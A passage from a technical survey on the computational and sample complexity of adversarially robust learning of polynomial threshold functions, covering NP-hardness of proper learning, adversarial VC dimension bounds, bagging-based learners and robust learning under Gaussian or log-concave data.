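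The resulting theorem shows that if NP ≠ RP and quadratic programming with gap g is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish samples on which some degree-2 PTF is δ-robust from samples on which none is robust at a radius of order δ/√g. A proper learner that reports failure therefore needs κ of at least order √g. One statement of the theorem in the paper allows the second radius to be larger than δ, but the proof uses a radius of order δ/√g.

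### How large the gap is

The size of g depends on what one assumes. According to *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020), Charikar and Wirth showed that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 11/13 of the maximum. This gives a gap of only 1.18, which is too small to offset the constant factors lost in the reduction.

Arora and co-authors proved in 2005 that the gap grows like (log n)^c for some constant c > 0. Their result needs the stronger assumption that no quasi-polynomial algorithm, with running time n^((log n)^O(1)), solves every problem in NP. Their reduction turns an NP problem into a quadratic program of quasi-polynomial size, so a polynomial-time learner for degree-2 PTFs would solve the NP problem in quasi-polynomial time. Since the learner may be randomised, the assumption must also cover randomised algorithms.

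All these assumptions remain unproved. The closest recent progress is on VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for it since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026.

Minzer and Zheng (2024), in *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs*, raised the exponent c in the gap from 1/6 to 1 − o(1), which is almost as large as it can be. In the problem they study, each vertex of a graph is assigned a symbol from an alphabet of size R, and each edge restricts the symbols at its two ends. A random assignment satisfies at least 1/R of the edges on average. They show that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some assignment satisfies nearly all edges from graphs where none satisfies more than about 1/R of them.

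The method of Arora and co-authors turns this graph problem into a quadratic program and roughly preserves the gap. However, the size of the program is exponential in R, so R can be only about log n. A gap of R^(1/6), from an earlier theorem of Khot and Safra, therefore became (log n)^(1/6), while a gap of nearly R becomes nearly log n. The square-root rule converts these gaps into lower bounds on κ:

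| Result | Factor for quadratic programming | Factor κ in the radius | κ at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and o(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness before 2024 | (log n)^(1/6 − o(1)) | (log n)^(1/12 − o(1)) | 1.2 |
| Hardness by Minzer and Zheng | (log n)^(1 − o(1)) | (log n)^(1/2 − o(1)) | 3.7 |
| Known algorithm | O(log n) | O(√log n) | 3.7 |

The upper and lower bounds now match up to constant factors and the o(1) in the exponent. They describe growth with n, and at any realistic dimension the constants matter as much as the logarithm, so the bounds do not show that a learner must lose a factor of 3.7 in a million dimensions.

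In 2019, the evidence that √log n might be optimal came partly from quadratic programs whose semidefinite relaxation overestimates the maximum by a factor of order log n. Minzer and Zheng's theorem is more general because it limits every polynomial-time algorithm, not just this method. For many other optimisation problems, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that even slightly outperforming semidefinite programming is NP-hard. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Minzer and Zheng's result does not depend on the conjecture.

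### Learners that escape the lower bounds

The lower bounds assume that the learner must recognise when no robust PTF exists, whereas the definition of robust learning allows any output in that case. This extra requirement makes little difference in ordinary learning, where anyone can test the output on the sample, but in robust learning that test is NP-hard.

A learner that is allowed to fail without reporting it can easily handle the hard samples for κ = 1. It computes the midpoint of each pair, which is the shared corner, and solves the linear equations for the coefficients to get xᵀAx − z. If any degree-2 PTF is δ-robust on the sample, this one is. If none is, the learner outputs a classifier that is not robust and cannot detect this. The reduction therefore does not show that degree-2 PTFs fail the original definition of robust learnability.

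One reviewer of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues asked for this restriction to appear in the theorem, but in the final version it appears in a remark after the theorem. The learner with κ of order √log n satisfies the restriction because it either certifies its output on the sample or reports failure, so it can fairly be compared with the lower bound.

The hardness result also does not rule out improper learners, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the label of the closest training example in ℓ∞ distance. If some classifier is δ-robust on the sample, examples with different labels must be at least 2δ apart. A point less than δ from one example is then more than δ from every example with the other label, so the rule labels it correctly. The hard distributions contain only polynomially many points, so a learner can see nearly all of them and achieve low robust error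 at the full radius. For data spread over n-dimensional space, the rule may need exponentially many examples, so this does not settle whether efficient improper learning is possible in general.

The two theorems also do not rule out a learner with both κ above 1 and constant error, such as one with κ = 2 and a robust error of 10%. The bound on κ applies to learners with error below about 1/n², because they must succeed on every point of the hard sample. The bound for constant error applies only at κ = 1.

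Finally, the points in the hard samples are carefully placed around a surface that encodes a hard problem. An algorithm could fail on such data and still work on every distribution that satisfies some natural condition.

### Hard tasks from cryptography

Ruling out improper learners usually requires a different kind of assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard argument. If a class of functions contains the decryption rule of a secure encryption scheme, a learner for the class could predict the decryption of new messages and so break the scheme, whatever form the learner's output takes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that NP-hardness is less suitable because it concerns the worst input, while a learner has to be accurate only on examples drawn from a distribution. The paper obtains lower bounds from NP-hardness, but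 only by also taking into account how many examples the learner uses.

Two papers from 2018 construct tasks where robust learning needs few examples but too much computation. The first, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), hides two well-separated distributions in a random low-dimensional subspace of Gaussian data. Many of their moments match those of a Gaussian, which makes the subspace hard to find. An ordinary learner can ignore the subspace because a simple halfspace classifies the unperturbed data well. Robust learning is possible with a polynomial number of examples, even against large perturbations. The theorem also has an ℓ∞ version.

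The hardness result in that paper holds for statistical query algorithms, which query averages over the distribution and receive approximate answers instead of seeing individual examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit this model. A robust learner in this model needs exponentially many queries, even with exponentially precise answers. The theorem does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, which do not fit the model, but Bubeck and colleagues expect the task to be hard for them too.

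Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to statistical queries. The task is to distinguish truly random bit strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. Their generator has a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone who knows the factors can recognise the generator's output. Under quadratic residuosity, a standard assumption in number theory, no polynomial-time algorithm without the factors does noticeably better than guessing.

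A key of order n bits allows about 2ⁿ candidate classifiers, so order n examples are enough to identify a good one by exhaustive search. A robust classifier exists because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all long strings, so a random string is unlikely to be near any of its outputs even after an adversary changes many bits. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that contains the label. An ordinary learner can read the label there, but an adversary can erase it with a small perturbation, which leaves the learner with the cryptographic problem.

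Awasthi and colleagues note that this gives a task that is hard to learn robustly for every constant κ. The result covers all polynomial-time learners, including improper ones, but it does not establish hardness for degree-2 PTFs, because the classifier that solves the task depends on a cryptographic key. A reviewer also objected that Bubeck and colleagues use the true-function notion of robust error, which would make the comparison invalid. The introduction of the first paper does use that notion, but the formal definitions in both papers require the classifier to output the given label throughout the ball.

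Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in the second construction. With the key, the classifier can recognise an exact output of the generator, but not one with altered bits, so it has to try every string that the adversary could have started from. For 1,000 bits, there are about 500,000 such strings if the adversary changes at most two bits, and more than 10²³ if it changes up to ten. The known classifier is therefore efficient only if the number of changed bits stays constant as n grows.

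Error-correcting codes solve this problem because the classifier can undo the changes before it uses the key. Degwekar and colleagues construct tasks on strings of m bits where ordinary learning is easy and some efficient classifier withstands m/8 changes, but robust learning is infeasible. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is the minimal assumption in cryptography.

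Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one can be used to construct one-way functions. Tasks with certain further properties also give a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if natural image classification produced cryptography of this kind. They therefore suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier may have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

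The converse assumes a strong form of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary reduces every efficient learner to guessing. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without implying any cryptography. The hard samples for degree-2 PTFs do not meet the strong definition, because the nearest-neighbour rule learns them.

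## How many examples a robust polynomial classifier needs

A PTF that is robust on its training sample will be robust on fresh data only if the sample is large enough. The proof of the published bound on that size uses a step that fails for degree 2 and above. Other arguments give larger bounds, which are still polynomial in n for every fixed degree. Two papers from 2026 show that a majority vote among several PTFs needs only order k/ε examples, the same order as ordinary learning.

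### A lemma borrowed from halfspaces

The training theorem of Awasthi and colleagues relies on a lemma about sample size. Under the lemma, with probability at least 1 − η, the robust error of every degree-d PTF differs from its robust error on the sample by at most

2√(2k log m/m) + √(log(1/η)/(2m)).

The paper justifies the bound in a single sentence, deriving it from the halfspace theorem by "viewing PTFs as linear classifiers in a higher dimensional space".

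That theorem gives halfspaces an adversarial VC dimension of n + 1, but only if the adversary can add the same set of vectors to every example. Lifting the data to coefficient space breaks this assumption. In one dimension with d = 2, the lifting is φ(x) = (x, x²), and a perturbation z moves the lifted point by (z, 2xz + z²). With δ = 0.5, the adversary can reach an arc of the parabola, whose shape depends on x:

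| x | Displacement at z = −0.5 | Displacement at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| 2 | (−0.5, −1.75) | (0.5, 2.25) |

The halfspace proof does not carry over directly to polynomials because the arc changes shape from one example to another. The arc's curvature does not matter, since a halfspace is robust on a set exactly when it is robust on the set's convex hull. The halfspace proof scales the weights so that every example has the same threshold δ. For p(x) = x², however, an adversary can lower the value by 1.75 at x = 2 and not at all at x = 0, and no scaling of the coefficients makes these two drops equal. Replacing the arcs with one large set that covers them all does not help, because the term 2xz grows without limit as x grows, and even on bounded data the larger set would count mistakes that no adversary can cause.

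*Using Existential Theory of the Reals to Bound VC Dimension* (Watkins and Phillips, 2022) also makes the general point that lifting preserves which side of the boundary a point is on, but not its distance from the boundary.

The lemma may be true even though its proof fails. On the real line, the adversarial VC dimension of degree-d PTFs is d + 1, which equals k. To see why, suppose that degree-d PTFs could produce every pattern of robust mistakes on d + 2 labelled points. Then examples with different labels must have disjoint intervals around them, since otherwise no classifier could be robustly correct on both. Number the examples from left to right, and choose the pattern of mistakes that forces the classifier to output +1 somewhere in the first interval, −1 somewhere in the second, and so on with alternating signs.

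These points can be chosen in increasing order. If two neighbours have different labels, their intervals are disjoint. If they have the same label, the classifier is robustly correct on one and mistaken on the other, so the mistake lies outside the correct one's interval. The classifier would therefore change its label d + 1 times, but a degree-d PTF can change it at most d times.

The lower bound of k holds in any dimension because, as with halfspaces, one can take k points that PTFs label in every possible way and move them far enough apart that every labelling is robust.

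### Removing the adversary from the condition

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed in two or more dimensions. The paper studies people who change their features to obtain a favourable decision, so a point counts as positive if any point in its neighbourhood is positive. Its examples include PTFs with ℓ∞ neighbourhoods.

The method rewrites the condition for a robust mistake so that it no longer mentions the perturbation. Let p(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², and take a negative example at x. Ignoring ties, the classifier makes a robust mistake if p(x + z) > 0 for some z between −δ and δ. The largest value of p on this interval is either at an end or at a peak inside, so a mistake occurs exactly when at least one of these holds:

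- p(x − δ) > 0.
- p(x + δ) > 0.
- c₂ < 0, p′(x − δ) ≥ 0, p′(x + δ) ≤ 0 and c₁² − 4c₀c₂ > 0.

With z eliminated, the signs of six polynomials in the coefficients determine whether there is a mistake. Two of the six do not depend on x, so m examples need 4m + 2 polynomials.

Tarski proved that every condition built from polynomial inequalities can be rewritten this way, a process called quantifier elimination. Modern versions of the theorem also bound the size of the rewritten condition. For a PTF in n dimensions, each example contributes at most D^O(nk) polynomials in the k coefficients, each of degree at most D^O(n). Here D bounds the number and degree of the polynomials in the original condition. That condition has 2n inequalities for the box and one for p, so log D is of order log(nd).

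The rest is counting. By a theorem of Warren, M polynomials of degree at most s in k variables can have at most (CMs/k)^k different combinations of signs, for some constant C. A sample of m examples therefore allows at most

(Cm)^k · D^O(k²n)

patterns of mistakes. If all 2^m patterns occur, m is at most of order k²n log D.

The argument above covers negative examples, where a mistake is a nearby point with output +1. For positive examples, the same argument applies to −p. If a set of labelled examples allows every pattern of robust mistakes, then so do its positive and negative parts. Each part therefore has O(k²n log D) examples, so the adversarial VC dimension of degree-d PTFs is O(k²n log D).

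The count also gives a slightly better sample bound than the dimension alone would. If one counts the polynomials for both labels together, the number of patterns grows like m^k, and RERM in the realizable setting needs order

(k log(1/ε) + k²n log D + log(1/η))/ε

examples. The factor log(1/ε) multiplies only k. The saving is real but the second term still dominates in practice: for n = 10 and d = 2, the first term would overtake it only if log(1/ε) exceeded several hundred.

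### A direct count at degree 2

One factor of k in k²n comes from the general elimination theorem, which allows the number of polynomials per example to grow exponentially with k. For quadratics, extending the one-dimensional list above to a box avoids this growth.

A box has 3ⁿ faces, including its corners and its interior, because each coordinate can be at its lower end, at its upper end or in between. A quadratic p reaches its largest value on the box either at a corner or at a stationary point inside some face. On each face, the stationary point solves a system of linear equations, so its coordinates are ratios of polynomials in the coefficients of p. If the system has many solutions, p is constant along them, and following them leads to a smaller face. Checking that the stationary point lies in the face and that p is positive there takes at most 2n + 2 polynomials of degree at most n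 + 1.

With m examples, this gives at most m · 3ⁿ(2n + 2) polynomials. Warren's theorem then bounds the adversarial VC dimension by order k log(3ⁿ), which is order kn. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| n (with d = 2) | k | kn | k²n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 660 | 43,560 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 515,100 | about 2.65 billion |

The true dimension lies between the values in the k and kn columns, up to a constant factor. If it is close to k, the lemma of Awasthi and colleagues is essentially correct.

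Either upper bound is enough to repair their training theorem, because their definition of robust learning allows a sample size polynomial in k, and n is at most k. Degree-2 PTFs therefore remain learnable in polynomial time with κ = O(√log n), but the proof now requires a larger sample.

### Euclidean perturbations

Watkins and Phillips show that the regions within Euclidean distance r of a polynomial curve or surface have VC dimension at most O(n · d^O(n)), which is exponential in the dimension n. Their proof uses an algorithm that takes d^O(n) arithmetic steps to decide whether a point lies in such a region, and a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum that converts this running time into a bound on the VC dimension.

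The converted bound is given as 4n(t + 2), where n is the number of input variables. The theorem instead uses the number of parameters, which here are the k coefficients and the radius. *Strategic PAC Learnability* gives a related bound of Goldberg and Jerrum in terms of the number of parameters.

For d ≥ 2 in many dimensions, the slip is harmless because k is itself at most d^O(n). It matters for curves given by a polynomial in one variable, where Watkins and Phillips claim a bound of order d. With t of order d, the correct count gives only a bound of order d². A bound of order d still holds for classifiers on the real line, because the Euclidean ball and the ℓ∞ ball are the same interval there, so the ordering argument above applies.

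A second mismatch is that the theorem is about graphs, the sets of points (x, P(x)), but Watkins and Phillips apply it to decision boundaries, where P(x) = 0. A circle, for example, can be a decision boundary but not the graph of a polynomial. The method still works if the algorithm searches the ball directly for a wrongly labelled point.

For any fixed degree, quantifier elimination gives a better result. A single quadratic inequality describes a Euclidean ball, so the bound O(k²n log D) applies again and is polynomial in n.

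### When every proper learner fails

A finite adversarial VC dimension guarantees that RERM works, but a finite VC dimension does not. The standard counterexample is from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). It uses several points, all labelled +1, with disjoint balls around them. For each subset of the points, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single place in the ball around each member of the subset, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same place, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But each classifier makes robust mistakes on exactly the points in its subset, so every pattern of mistakes occurs.

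For a proper learner that sees m examples, a hard class consists of the classifiers that fail on exactly m of 3m fixed points. The data are uniform over 2m of these points, chosen at random, so one classifier in the class has robust error zero. The learner sees at most m of the 2m points. The classifier it outputs fails on m points, and even if the learner has seen none of those m, on average at least half of them are among the 2m points the data come from. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and they combine such classes for every m into one class that no proper learner can learn.

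An improper learner can simply output the constant classifier +1, which makes no mistakes on these data. A majority vote among any three of the classifiers is also the constant +1, because at most one of the three outputs −1 at any point.

PTFs of fixed degree cannot represent this class. On the real line, a classifier with m separate dips to −1 changes its label 2m times, so it needs a polynomial of degree at least 2m. *Strategic PAC Learnability* gives an even more extreme class on the line, whose VC dimension is 1 but becomes infinite under interval perturbations of any positive radius. That class also relies on isolated points whose positions encode arbitrary subsets.

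The shape of the perturbation sets also matters. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) construct perturbation sets that defeat every proper learner for halfspaces whose boundaries pass within some fixed distance of the origin. All the examples are negative, and each of these halfspaces outputs +1 somewhere on a sphere whose radius is slightly larger than that distance. They cut the sphere into pieces, one for each choice of m examples out of 3m, and add each piece to the perturbation sets of its m examples. Every halfspace then fails on at least m examples, as in the previous construction. They acknowledge that these sets, which are scattered over the sphere, are unlikely to represent any practical attack.

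*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives a sufficient condition for proper learning. Each classifier has a set of points near which its label changes. A proper learner exists if both the class and the collection of these sets have finite VC dimension. PTFs meet this condition when the perturbation sets are ℓ∞ balls, again by quantifier elimination.

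Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the probability that a classifier changes its label near a random point. But even knowing this probability and the ordinary error exactly does not always identify the classifier with the lowest robust error, because robust error also depends on how often the classifier both mislabels a point and changes its label nearby.

### Voting among robust classifiers

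The first general learner for robust error, from 2019, could need exponentially many examples in the VC dimension. In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that order

(V + log(1/η))/ε

examples are enough in the realizable setting, for every class of VC dimension V and every choice of perturbation sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same independently in September. For PTFs, V = k, so the bound contains neither the extra factor n nor the second factor k.

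Both learners use bagging, a method from 1996. They run RERM on many random subsamples and output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers at each point. Montasser draws each subsample with replacement, while Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2. The exact version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner takes the vote over all 2^m subsets of the sample.

The proof removes each of the m examples in turn and checks whether the vote trained on the other m − 1 makes a robust mistake on it. Let q be the number of such mistakes. The claim is that q is at most 60V. For each mistake i, fix one point zᵢ in the perturbation set of example i that the vote labels wrongly.

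1. Half of the 2^m subsets omit example i. Since the vote among them is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2^m.
2. On average, then, a subset's classifier is wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the q fixed points. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label q fixed points in at most (eq/V)^V ways when q ≥ V. Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/V)^V) subsets.
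4. If a subset contains example i, its classifier is robustly correct on that example and hence right at zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has a mistake. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V.

At q = 60V, the left side is 4,096^V and the right side is about 16 · 163^V, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q.

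Since the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the vote trained on m − 1 of them has expected robust error at most 60V/m. For degree-2 PTFs in 10 dimensions, this bound is 3,960/m, which falls to 10% at 39,600 examples. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, both papers combine votes trained on initial portions of the sample of different lengths.

The proof does not use the adversarial VC dimension because it fixes the points zᵢ before counting labelings, so Sauer's lemma applies to ordinary labels at q fixed points. This works because a majority vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong there. In the counterexample to proper learning, the classifiers are wrong at different points, so the vote makes no robust mistakes.

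### Noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, let OPT be the lowest robust error in the class and let a = (V + log(1/η))/m. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has robust error at most

OPT + C(√(OPT · a) + a)

for some constant C. Order (V + log(1/η))/ε² examples are therefore enough to come within ε of OPT, which again matches ordinary learning. A simple majority is too crude here, so the learner uses held-out examples to choose the share of votes needed for the label +1. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log² m next to V.

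These bounds count examples and assume that the learner can run RERM, which is intractable with noisy labels even for halfspaces.

### The number of RERM calls

A vote over all 2^m subsets is infeasible to compute, but a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's learner makes O(V\* + log(1/η)) calls to RERM, where V\* is the dual VC dimension (the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped). The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas the 2019 learner used boosting, in which each step depends on the previous ones.

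The dual dimension V\* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1. Montasser constructs classes with a dual dimension this large on which every learner that makes fewer than V\* calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it receives. In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers is enough.

For PTFs, V\* is at most k. A PTF is a vector of k coefficients. Each input x splits these vectors into two groups by the label they give x, and the boundary between the groups is a hyperplane through the origin. The VC dimension of such splits is k. Degree-2 PTFs in 10 dimensions therefore need on the order of 66 calls, plus a term for the failure probability.

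Montasser's lower bound does not apply to PTFs with ℓ∞ balls, because a single RERM call also works there if the sample is larger. At degree 2, a learner can make either one call on a sample whose size grows with kn, or order k calls on a sample whose size grows with k.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also show how, for some classes, a learner can output a single member of the class instead of a vote. Let the projection number K be the smallest integer K ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/K of the collection disagree with it. Such a proper learner then needs on the order of (KV log K + log(1/η))/ε examples, for any perturbation sets.

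For PTFs, K is at most k + 1. By the centrepoint theorem, any finite set of vectors in k dimensions has a central point such that every closed halfspace containing it also contains at least 1/(k + 1) of the vectors. Take the vectors to be the coefficients of a collection of PTFs. If the PTF whose coefficients are the central point disagreed with the collection's majority at some input, at least 1/(k + 1) of the collection would disagree there too. PTFs therefore have a proper robust learner that needs order (k² log k + log(1/η))/ε examples, even for perturbation sets of arbitrary shape.

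This does not contradict the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues on halfspaces near the origin, because their class excludes constant classifiers, and the central classifier of several such halfspaces can be constant.

### The degree-2 trainer as an oracle

Exact RERM at degree 2 is intractable, but the approximate trainer can probably replace it. The following argument is an inference from the two sets of results and does not appear in any of the papers.

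Suppose that some degree-2 PTF has zero δ-robust error. It then makes no robust mistakes on any part of the sample, so the trainer can find a degree-2 PTF with no robust mistakes on that part at radius δ/κ. This PTF is an exact solution of RERM at radius δ/κ, which is all that bagging requires of its oracle. A vote among order k trained PTFs should therefore have robust error at most ε at radius δ/κ, using order (k + log(1/η))/ε examples and polynomial time.

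The proofs assume that the oracle always returns the same classifier for the same sample. The version of the trainer that solves one semidefinite program does so, apart from numerical error, because it uses no randomness.

The majority vote would be improper, so it would fall outside Awasthi and colleagues' definition. It would also be harder to certify. The vote is robust at a point if more than half of the PTFs pass the semidefinite check there with the same label. But it may also be robust where no individual PTF is, if the PTFs fail under different perturbations, and the check cannot detect this.

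The argument does not extend to noisy labels, because a single wrong label can defeat the trainer.

### Tolerant learning

The approximation factor κ corresponds to the tolerance τ in the theory of sample sizes. In tolerant learning, the learner is judged at radius r but compared with the best classifier at the larger radius (1 + τ)r. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses these two radii, with a different letter for τ. Setting r = δ/κ and τ = κ − 1 gives the guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues, who also require a polynomial running time and a proper output.

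Researchers introduced tolerance to save examples. The learner of Ashtiani and colleagues runs RERM once at the larger radius and then smooths the result, giving each point the majority label of a small ball around it. In the counterexample to proper learning, smoothing removes the isolated places where the classifier outputs −1. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

V(log V + n log(1 + 1/τ))/ε

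examples, plus a term for the failure probability. The smoothing step makes it improper, and some such step is unavoidable in general. Ashtiani and colleagues construct, in every dimension, a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even with tolerance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a variant of RERM is a proper tolerant learner for any perturbation sets of bounded diameter if, roughly, for each classifier in the class, every point lies in some ball that the classifier labels uniformly. For other classes, their bound replaces the VC dimension with the adversarial VC dimension for balls of a fixed radius. This dimension is finite for PTFs by the elimination bound, so the result covers them too.

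The 2026 bounds remove the statistical reason for tolerance. Bagging needs order V/ε examples, plus the term for the failure probability, with no dependence on n or τ, and it works when the two radii are equal. If exact RERM were feasible for degree-2 PTFs, bagging could match the sample complexity of ordinary learning at the full radius δ, so a κ above 1 reduces only the running time.

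## Training when the data are Gaussian or log-concave

The learner for degree-2 PTFs assumes that some PTF has zero robust error. Gaussian data satisfy this assumption only if every point has the same label. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so a classifier with zero robust error must be constant on a ball around almost every point. These balls overlap, so the classifier must be constant on the whole space. For Gaussian data with both labels, we can assume at most that few points lie near the boundary.

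A learner that knows the distribution can tolerate arbitrary label noise, handle classes much broader than halfspaces, and avoid solving a hard optimisation problem at each point. The known results are for Euclidean perturbations, where the adversary may add any z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ r.

### Polynomial regression

Polynomial regression with labels 0 and 1 has two steps. The learner first solves a linear program in k coefficients to find the polynomial p of degree at most d that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| on the sample. It then picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and outputs label 1 wherever p(x) ≥ t. The result is a PTF because p − t is also a polynomial.

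A threshold drawn uniformly from [0, 1] misclassifies (x, y) with probability at most |p(x) − y|, so a good fit gives a low classification error. For example, if p(x) = 0.7 and the label is 1, the classifier is wrong for thresholds above 0.7, which have probability 0.3 = |0.7 − 1|.

The method tolerates any kind of label noise. Suppose the best halfspace f has error opt, and some polynomial q of degree d differs from f by at most ε on average. Then the average of |q(x) − y| is at most opt + ε, no matter which labels are wrong. The fitted polynomial p fits the sample at least as well as q does, so with enough examples the learner's error is at most opt + O(ε).

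For halfspaces and Gaussian data, degree Õ(1/ε²) is enough, and the running time is n^Õ(1/ε²). The distribution-free learners for noisy halfspaces would need time exponential in n/r² on such data, because Gaussian points have length about √n, so the normalised margin is only r/√n. Regression is still far from practical. For ε = 0.1, the degree is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, and a polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients.

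### Boundary volume and surface area

The boundary volume of a classifier f at radius r is the probability that a random point has a differently labelled point within distance r:

Bdry_r(f) = Pr over x [ some z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ r has f(x + z) ≠ f(x) ].

This is the constant-label notion of robust error, and adding the ordinary error gives an upper bound on the given-label robust error.

For a halfspace through the origin and standard Gaussian data, the boundary volume Bdry_r(f) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is within r of zero, which is about 0.8r for small r. The Gaussian surface area Γ(f) is the limit of Bdry_r(f)/(2r) as r shrinks to zero, so it is about 0.4 for this halfspace.

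Surface area determines the degree that regression needs. Smoothing replaces f(x) with the average of f(√(1 − σ²)·x + σg) over Gaussian noise g. The noise changes the label only near the boundary, so smoothing changes f by order Γσ on average. Smoothing also shrinks the high-degree parts of f's expansion into Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, because it multiplies the degree-j part by (1 − σ²)^(j/2). With σ = 0.1, it multiplies the part of degree 1,000 by less than 0.007. A polynomial of degree about 1/σ², up to logarithmic factors, can therefore approximate the smoothed function, and choosing σ = ε/Γ keeps the smoothing error near ε.

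This gives degree Γ²/ε² up to logarithmic factors. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio connected surface area to running time in 2008 with a bound of n^O(Γ²/ε⁴), and Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer improved the bound to n^Õ(Γ²/ε²) in 2026. A class whose members all have small boundary volume also has small surface area, so regression learns it quickly.

### Fragile outputs

A robust target does not guarantee a robust output. For sgn(x₁x₂…x₁₀₀), a PTF of the degree that regression uses for ε = 0.1, the distance from x to the boundary is the smallest |xᵢ|. One coordinate is within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8%. The probability that at least one of the 100 is that close is

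1 − (1 − 0.00798)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

A halfspace through the origin has a boundary volume of only 0.8% at this radius.

If a halfspace produced the labels, an accurate learner would not output this product, because it disagrees with any halfspace through the origin on about half of the points. But if the labels follow the product itself, every halfspace has error close to 50%, and the accuracy guarantee allows the learner to output the product. So neither the degree nor the accuracy guarantee limits the boundary volume of a PTF.

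When the labels come from a halfspace, the danger is small islands where the output has the wrong label. These islands can have almost no mass or surface area and still be near many points. In the plane, a disc of radius 0.001 has a perimeter of about 0.006, but the points within 0.1 of it cover an area of about 0.03, which is about 25 times the area of a strip as long as the perimeter that extends 0.1 to each side. The ratio is much larger in higher dimensions.

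### A robust learner for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm removes the islands for halfspaces while keeping the running time of regression. It requires the data distribution to be isotropic (mean zero and identity covariance), log-concave (the logarithm of the density is concave) and subgaussian (tails no heavier than a Gaussian's). The Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube both meet these conditions.

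The algorithm replaces the adversary with random noise, which is easier to handle. The noise sensitivity φ(x) is the probability that adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10r to each coordinate of x changes the label f assigns. A point is isolated if φ(x) > 0.8. A halfspace has no isolated points, because the noise moves a point away from the boundary or parallel to it with probability at least 1/2, so φ(x) is at most 1/2.

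In the last step of the algorithm, a local corrector takes a PTF g and estimates φ(x). If x is isolated, the corrector outputs the opposite of g(x), and otherwise it outputs g(x). To see why this gives robustness, take a point x with φ(x) ≤ 0.1 and any x′ within distance r of it. The clouds of noisy copies around x and x′ are so wide that shifting one by r changes the probability of any event by at most r/(20r) = 5%, so at most 15% of the cloud around x′ has a label other than g(x).

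- If g(x′) = g(x), then φ(x′) is at most 0.15, and the corrector keeps the label.
- If g(x′) ≠ g(x), then φ(x′) is at least 0.85, and the corrector flips it.

Either way, the output at x′ is g(x), so the corrected classifier is constant on the ball around x. The gap between 0.15 and 0.8 allows for errors in estimating φ.

The corrector needs a PTF with low average noise sensitivity, so that few points have φ(x) > 0.1, and with few isolated points, so that few labels change. Lange and Vasilyan obtain one by adding two constraints to the regression. The first limits the average change in the polynomial p under the noise to 100r + ε. The second limits isolation, using the amount by which the noise sensitivity exceeds 0.6. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients of p. The usual polynomial approximation to a halfspace satisfies them because it is close to the halfspace on both the noisy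 and the original data.

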